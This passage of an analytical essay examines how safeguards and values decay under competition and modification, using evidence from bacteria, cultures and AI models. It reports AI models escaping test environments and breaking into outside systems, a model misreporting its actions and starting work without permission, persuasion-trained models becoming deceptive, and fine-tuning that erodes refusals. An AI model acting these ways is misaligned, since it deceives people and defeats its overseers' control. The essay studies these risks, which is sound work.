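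The ribose result did not generalize well to the bacterium's other foods. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured how fast the evolved bacteria grew on a range of foods they had not received for decades. Some populations had become *mutators*, with defects in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. The table gives the number of combinations of strain and food in which growth became faster or slower than the ancestor's.

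| Strains | After 20,000 generations | After 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 118 faster, 58 slower | 80 faster, 52 slower |
| Mutators | 47 faster, 41 slower | 39 faster, 115 slower |

After 50,000 generations, the strains with normal mutation rates had gained more of these abilities than they had lost, and the heavy losses were in the mutators. If losing the abilities had been an advantage, the normal strains should have lost them too. Leiby and Marx conclude that most of the erosion came from accumulated mutations rather than trade-offs with growth on glucose. They did not test the mutations one by one, and some of the "unused" foods may have leaked from living or dead cells, which would have maintained selection for the ability to eat them.

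Earlier researchers reached the opposite conclusion because they measured respiration, which seemed to decline on almost every food. Leiby and Marx found that respiration had also declined on glucose, even though the bacteria had obviously improved on it.

A trait also becomes dispensable when another source supplies what it used to provide. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, supplied *E. coli* with amino acids that it normally makes itself. Mutants that could no longer make them evolved in almost every population in under 2,000 generations. Such mutants also evolved without the supply, but to a much smaller extent. A company that can rely on a regulator or an outside evaluator to catch its mistakes may likewise find its own safety team an unnecessary expense.

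In the wild, decay and selection are harder to separate. Sticklebacks are small fish that have repeatedly moved from the sea into lakes and rivers, where they no longer need to tolerate salt water. *Is phenotypic plasticity use-it-or-lose-it?* (2025) compares wild populations and finds that they kept or even widened their tolerance at first, but that most, though not all, lost it over the longer term. The less adaptable populations grew faster in fresh water, which suggests that the ability had a cost, but the comparison can't show how much of the loss that cost caused.

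### Organisations and cultures

Organisations lose abilities in much the same way when the people who have them leave. In the 2000s the US government wanted to refurbish some nuclear warheads and found that it could no longer make Fogbank, one of the materials needed. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The knowledge was lost even though losing it gave nobody an advantage. Safeguards can be lost in the same way if they depend on a few people knowing why a rule exists.

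Hanson makes a much broader claim about whole cultures, for instance in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). For most of history, he argues, humanity lived in many small cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those whose customs served them badly. Today a few huge cultures share most of their deepest norms, are rich and mostly at peace, and change their values quickly. With little variety and weak selection, nothing keeps these changes useful, so he expects values to become steadily less adaptive. His main example is falling birth rates. Hanson uses "drift" for any change that selection doesn't control, including fashions and political campaigns, while biologists use it only for chance effects.

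With only ten competitors, even a type with a 10% cost has a fair chance of taking over. If the competitors are cultures, a round of competition may also last for centuries.

But much of what people do varies *within* a culture. Firms, families and towns try different things, and others copy what works. Hanson accepts this for technology and business methods but not for norms that a whole culture enforces, because someone who breaks such a norm is punished socially before anyone can see whether the alternative works better. That is a fair point about some norms, but cultures tolerate very different amounts of dissent, and people can notice a problem and change what they do before their society collapses.

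Selection between groups may also be stronger than it seems. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. If that continued while the rest of the US population stayed at its present size, the Amish would outnumber everyone else in a little under 200 years. Hanson thinks that insular, fertile religious groups may eventually become dominant. His theory then predicts that today's dominant values will first decay for lack of competition and later lose to competitors, but neither stage is obviously a correction. A value can be maladaptive in his sense and still be good, as Bostrom's second scenario shows.

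### Exact copies and changing minds

Software can avoid the copying errors that degrade genes. Suppose an AI model takes up 10 trillion bits and each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of being wrong. A single copy then contains about 10,000 errors. With three independent copies and a majority vote on every bit, only about one reconstructed model in 33,000 contains any error. More copies or better error-correcting codes reduce that rate further. This is why Shulman could treat accidental changes to a probe's goals as negligible. In the formula, *m* is practically zero, and a value without a cost could last indefinitely.

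Bostrom doubted that exact copying alone would stop evolution, because minds can also change by learning and by combining parts of different minds. An error-correcting code would preserve these changes as faithfully as it preserved the original. The uploads he imagined might copy every module perfectly and still lose their love of conversation by connecting the modules in a new way.

Current AI models can easily lose a trait that nothing maintains. Developers often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of dangerous requests to which it gave harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The training examples did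 not reward harmful answers, but they also contained nothing that would maintain the refusals.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) suggests a reason. It shows that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, where a refusal normally begins. Further training easily disturbs this effect. When Qi and colleagues restricted how far fine-tuning could change those opening words, a Llama 2 model trained to summarise dialogues gave harmful answers about 3% of the time instead of 23%, and its summaries were only slightly worse. Llama 2 is old and small, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but the result shows that a large loss of safety can be prevented with only a small drop in performance.

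An agent's behaviour can change even if its underlying model does not. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that improve themselves, for example by recording past tasks in a memory and consulting it later. One coding agent refused 99.4% of malicious requests before it built up such a memory and 54.4% afterwards. Checking that every copy of its model was exact would not have revealed the problem, because the change was in the memory.

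*Distillation*, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, is another imperfect way to pass on values. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they had started from. The new training improved their reasoning but evidently did not maintain their caution. Distillation can also pass on more than developers intend. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so developers can't rely on it to transfer a good value between model families.

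If each round of fine-tuning disabled a value in 5% of models (*m* = 0.05), competition would be the main cause of the value's disappearance only if its cost exceeded 10% per round. With a cost of 1%, careless modification would cause about nine tenths of the loss.

### Testing in place of selection

A major new model inherits even less automatically than a fine-tuned one. When a developer trains a model from scratch, nothing copies the old model's values into the new weights, so the developer has to train them in again with whatever data, methods and staff it still has. If a value fails to carry over in 2% of new models and nobody notices, it has an even chance of being gone after 34 releases. That would take about seven years if releases are eleven weeks apart, as Anthropic's Opus models have been.

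Regular testing can maintain a trait that selection no longer maintains. If a test before each release finds nine out of ten failures, and the developer repairs them, the rate of loss falls to 0.2% per model and the decay takes about 73 years instead of seven. The test then acts like the deadly environmental change in the model by Masel, King and Maughan, which removes everything that lacks the trait. This works only if the developer acts on a failed test instead of recording it and releasing the model anyway.

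A single developer should also test far more often than the 18 times in the biological result, because a developer that replaces all its copies at once can lose a value everywhere on the same day, while in a large population many individuals still have a trait long after the first ones have lost it. Recovery is easier than in biology, though, because the developer can go back to the old weights and training data if it kept them, or learn the method from a competitor, much as a group of organisms with the trait can replace one that lost it.

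A test that compares each version only with the previous one can miss gradual erosion. If every update lowers a model's refusal rate by half a percentage point and the test raises an alarm at a drop of three points, the rate will fall by ten points over twenty updates without an alarm. Comparing each version with a fixed standard would catch the decline at the sixth update. But if a developer asks the same hundred questions every time, training may preserve the right answers to those questions while the model's behaviour elsewhere decays.

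Maintaining a value costs money, even if having it costs nothing. If tests and repairs add 1% to a developer's expenses, competition acts on that 1% as it does on any other overhead. A rival that stops testing saves the money at once and keeps the value for a while.

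## Costs measured in AI systems and how they fare under competition

The cost of a safeguard includes testing and repair, but safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the *alignment tax* or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues with first studying it, in 2021.

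Early studies differed on whether training a model on human ratings made it worse at other tasks. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers. The model got worse at translating French and at some tests of reading comprehension, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training made their small models worse at many tasks, while their larger models did as well as before or better.

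### Losses in accuracy

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, raised the question again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions, and compared two sets of examples. In SafeChain the model reasons at length before it answers, while in DirectRefusal it gives a short, fixed line of thought and then refuses. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

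| Version of the model | Accuracy | Relative loss | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 11% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 49% | 0.8% |

These losses are much larger than the 0.1% and 1% costs in the running example, but the 11% figure is uncertain. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, and three extra failures on that test account for almost half of the drop in the average.

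Results for two other models suggest that the loss does not come only from making a model safer. After SafeChain training, a model from DeepSeek gave fewer harmful answers (42% instead of 51%) and lost only one percentage point on the science test, or two questions out of 198. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points on the same test and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because SafeChain's examples came from a related model and resembled its own way of reasoning. If so, much of the loss comes from training a model on unfamiliar text, and more familiar examples could avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* follows up on this idea and also describes a method that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning fixed during safety training.

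Researchers still disagree about whether the tax can reach zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss as inevitable and reports that a slight loss remained even after the best remedies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how researchers train and test the model, so nobody should assume it. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes training with rewards that a program can check, and counts a tax only if reasoning falls below its original level. In a comparison of 32 models, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This shows that a model can be both safe and good at reasoning, but not how much reasoning ability it lost in being made safe.

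The cost measured in academic experiments is probably higher than a leading developer would face, because such a developer can mix safety examples with the rest of its training data and try many training methods. The experiments may also leave some losses unmeasured. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that alignment training makes a model's answers less varied and makes its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

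### Computing, refused work and delay

For SafeChain, the safety training itself took Huang and colleagues only about 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, and a developer does it once per model. Safeguards that run with every request need more computing. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs only a small fraction of the computing those filters used. A safeguard's overhead can therefore start well above 10% and fall sharply before many rounds of competition have passed.

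The 2025 filters also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. Some of those refusals are mistakes, which better engineering can reduce, but in others the developer deliberately gives up the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI plans to win back some of that work by giving vetted security specialists a less restricted version.

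A pause in development is a level cost, and it can be larger than any of these. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that stops for two weeks ends up about 8% below where it would have been, and one that stops for a year ends up 88% below.

### Models trained to win an audience

These measurements show how large a cost is, but not what happens to the value under competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned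 to predict the audience's comments.

A separate AI model checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for text feedback on new items. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat its untrained version in 55.9% of contests.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate | Harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
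| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In most cases the models became more deceptive, despite instructions to stay truthful. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

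El and Zou's figures don't show that dishonesty caused most of the models' success, although their title refers to a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for success. Llama's misrepresentations rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional one turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. On that assumption, a Llama that avoided them would lose at most about 0.6% of its wins. For Qwen on social media, the extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained. These limits depend on the checker, which may have missed exaggerations that helped persuade people.

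The experiment shows that a reward for winning can weaken honesty without anybody intending it, but it does not measure how much success a model would lose by staying honest. To measure that, El and Zou would have needed to train another model for the same success using only truthful messages. If that model had won almost as often, a developer could have kept honesty with little loss of success. Llama's social media posts suggest that this is possible, since they won more often and contained less disinformation.

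### Race models and the strength of selection

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competition between developers rather than between messages. Two developers race towards a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one moves *r* times as fast but loses everything with probability *q*.

Suppose the prize is so large that nothing else matters. Two safe developers tie and share it. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish *r* times sooner, so they earn *r* × (1 − *q*) times as much per round. Everybody is therefore better off safe if

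*q* > 1 − 1/*r*.

When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, however, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Counting both kinds of opponent, an unsafe developer earns 3*r* × (1 − *q*) times as much as a safe one. Selection favours safety only if

*q* > 1 − 1/(3*r*).

| Speed advantage of unsafe work | Everybody is better off safe if *q* exceeds | Selection favours safety if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
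| 0.1% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 1% | 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% |

Han and colleagues use the 50% figure. Smaller figures lead to almost the same outcome, because the developer with the slightest lead wins everything, as in Bertrand competition. If luck also affected who finished first, a 0.1% advantage would make little difference. The result also changes if the prize is very distant, because developers then depend mainly on what they earn along the way. In that case, safe developers do better if setbacks are likely enough or customers often catch unsafe work.

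The model turns earnings into selection through copying. One of 100 developers compares itself with another and copies it with the probability given by the formula for users of AI assistants in the opening section. That formula contains the selection intensity *β*. If one type always earns Δ more than the other, a single newcomer of the better type takes over a population of *Z* with probability

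(1 − e^(−*β*Δ)) / (1 − e^(−*Zβ*Δ)).

This is Kimura's formula for a newcomer, with *β*Δ in place of 2*s*. With *Z* at 100 and Δ at 1, the newcomer's chance of taking over is 1% when *β* is zero, 1.6% when it is 0.01, 9.5% at 0.1 and 63% at 1. The same cost can therefore be effectively neutral or nearly decisive, depending on how closely developers follow each other's results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes *β* as the speed at which agents adopt their peers' successful behaviour, or at which users and developers replace them. Nobody has measured *β* for AI companies.

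These models leave out what happens after an accident. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, agents that share a model can all fail together, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped them. Suppose helping people costs a type of agent 1% of its growth per round, and a shared failure happens once every 100 rounds on average. If people then restore half of the helpful agents but only a tenth of the selfish ones, the helpful type gains about 1.6% per round relative to the selfish type, more than the 1% it loses by helping. It loses that advantage if people can't tell the two types apart, or if the agents learn to restore themselves.

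### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had no time limit, so Anthropic could not have known how far behind it might fall.

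Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work that summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted part of its training for two weeks (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations during tests.

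In September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed tests of safety and honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). The model wrote better than its predecessor and could do more steps of a task without help. But it also misreported its own actions more often and sometimes started work without permission, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI decided to use it as the basis for further training and for new GPT-6 models. If a replacement took nine weeks, OpenAI's usual gap between releases, and GPT-6.1 had kept up with the recent trend in capability, customers would spend those weeks with a model about 30% less capable than they might have had.

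OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these costs even though they were far larger than 1%. Each pause was a level cost that would probably end, whereas the pledge could have required a pause of any length. The pauses also protected the companies, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws, so the pauses are weak evidence that a company will bear a large cost purely for other people's sake. The cancelled release is better evidence about models, because the developer chose the more honest model over the more capable one.

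Neither company promised to stop alone for as long as necessary. OpenAI said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control, and Anthropic's October share filing still made a slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry.

### Giving up a value before it costs anything

As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's pledge had never forced it to pause, so the pledge had not yet put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic dropped the pledge because a future pause might do so. This is *anticipatory abandonment*, in which a firm gives up a value because it expects to lose by keeping it, before any selection has taken place.

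Selection depends on a value's true cost, but managers may abandon the value earlier because of what they believe it costs. Suppose a safeguard slows a firm's growth by 1% a round, but its manager thinks the slowdown is 10%. The manager expects the firm's market share to fall from half to 1% in 44 rounds, when it would actually take 460, and may drop the safeguard in the first round.

Beliefs about rivals can have the same effect even when everybody knows the cost. Two firms might each value a safeguard at 2% of revenue, but lose 10% of revenue if they keep it while the other drops it. Each firm then does better to drop the safeguard if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in five. Both may drop it out of suspicion, although both would have kept it if they had trusted each other.

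In a larger industry, one firm dropping a safeguard can lead others to drop it too. Suppose that one of ten firms drops a safeguard for reasons of its own, a second drops it once one firm has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up dropping it, though none has lost a customer. If the second firm had waited until two others had dropped it, nine firms would have kept it. A public agreement can prevent this if it makes each firm confident that the others will keep the safeguard. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) studies such commitments using the same copying rule as Han and colleagues.

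In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race for money. In each round, a player chose either safe work, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe work, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The winner received a large prize, but a winner who had always chosen unsafe work had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Among the 338 players analysed, 64% of choices were unsafe in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two groups.

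Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took no less risk at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. Despite the paper's title, the effect of falling behind was less certain, because it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

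Players made these choices before anyone had lost the race, so people can abandon safety long before competition removes anyone. But unsafe work also paid more in every round, and some players may just have wanted the money. The model that best fitted their behaviour had a *β* of only 0.01. At that strength, a player has a 73% chance of copying someone who is ahead by the entire prize and a 50.25% chance of copying someone who is ahead by 1% of it. If developers behaved like these players, they would react to a rival who was about to win outright but hardly notice a 1% difference in earnings.

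### Estimates for four populations

The smallest cost that competition is likely to remove depends on what is competing. The table gives rough estimates for four populations. A cost counts as removable if, when both types start out equally common, the costly type has less than a 1% chance of winning by luck and would fall to 1% of the population within ten years. The first condition requires a cost of at least about 4.6 divided by the effective number of competitors, and the second requires at least about 4.6 divided by the number of rounds in that time.

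| Population | Effective number | Length of a round | Main source of noise | Smallest cost likely to be removed, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier firms | 10 | 1 year | Luck that affects a whole firm | about 40% |
| Released models | 50 | 7 weeks | Improvements that come with the cost | about 10% |
| Modified versions tested by one developer | 100 | 1 week | Errors in tests | about 0.4% |
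| Running copies of an agent | 5,000 | 1 day | Luck in individual tasks | about 0.1% |

The figure for firms is high because they reinvest only ten times in ten years. It applies to growth costs and assumes that firms have no fixed costs and never change their policies, so in practice competition could eliminate a much smaller cost.

Customers give most of their work to a few of the hundreds of released models, so the effective number of models is smaller, and 50 is a guess. Even a safeguard with a cost above 10% could survive for a time in this population, because customers can't buy a new model's improvements without its safeguard.

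The estimate for modified versions assumes that a developer keeps 100 of them. To fill each place in the next week's batch, the developer draws two at random, tests each on a fresh set of 500 questions, and copies the one with the higher score. If the versions answer about half the questions correctly, this procedure turns a 0.4% cost into a disadvantage of about 5% in being copied. If the developer instead dropped a safeguard only after a statistically significant result on those 500 questions, it would reliably detect only costs of about 18% or more.

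The last row starts from 10,000 copies. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* reports that OpenAI ran about that many agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. The row assumes that about half of the copies succeed at their task each day and that the operator replaces all of them with copies of the successful ones, which halves the effective number. Competition can remove a cost only if the copies differ in some way that they pass on, such as their instructions or stored memories. If the operator restarts every copy from the same saved version each morning, competition among them can't remove the cost, however large it is.

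The percentages in different rows measure different things, since a 1% loss of accuracy may not slow a firm's growth by 1%. With that caution, the 0.38% of requests that Anthropic's 2025 filters refused, rightly or wrongly, is close to the smallest cost that developers can act on using their own tests, and far below the smallest that customers can act on when choosing between released models. The 11% loss of accuracy after SafeChain training is large enough for both developers and customers to act on.
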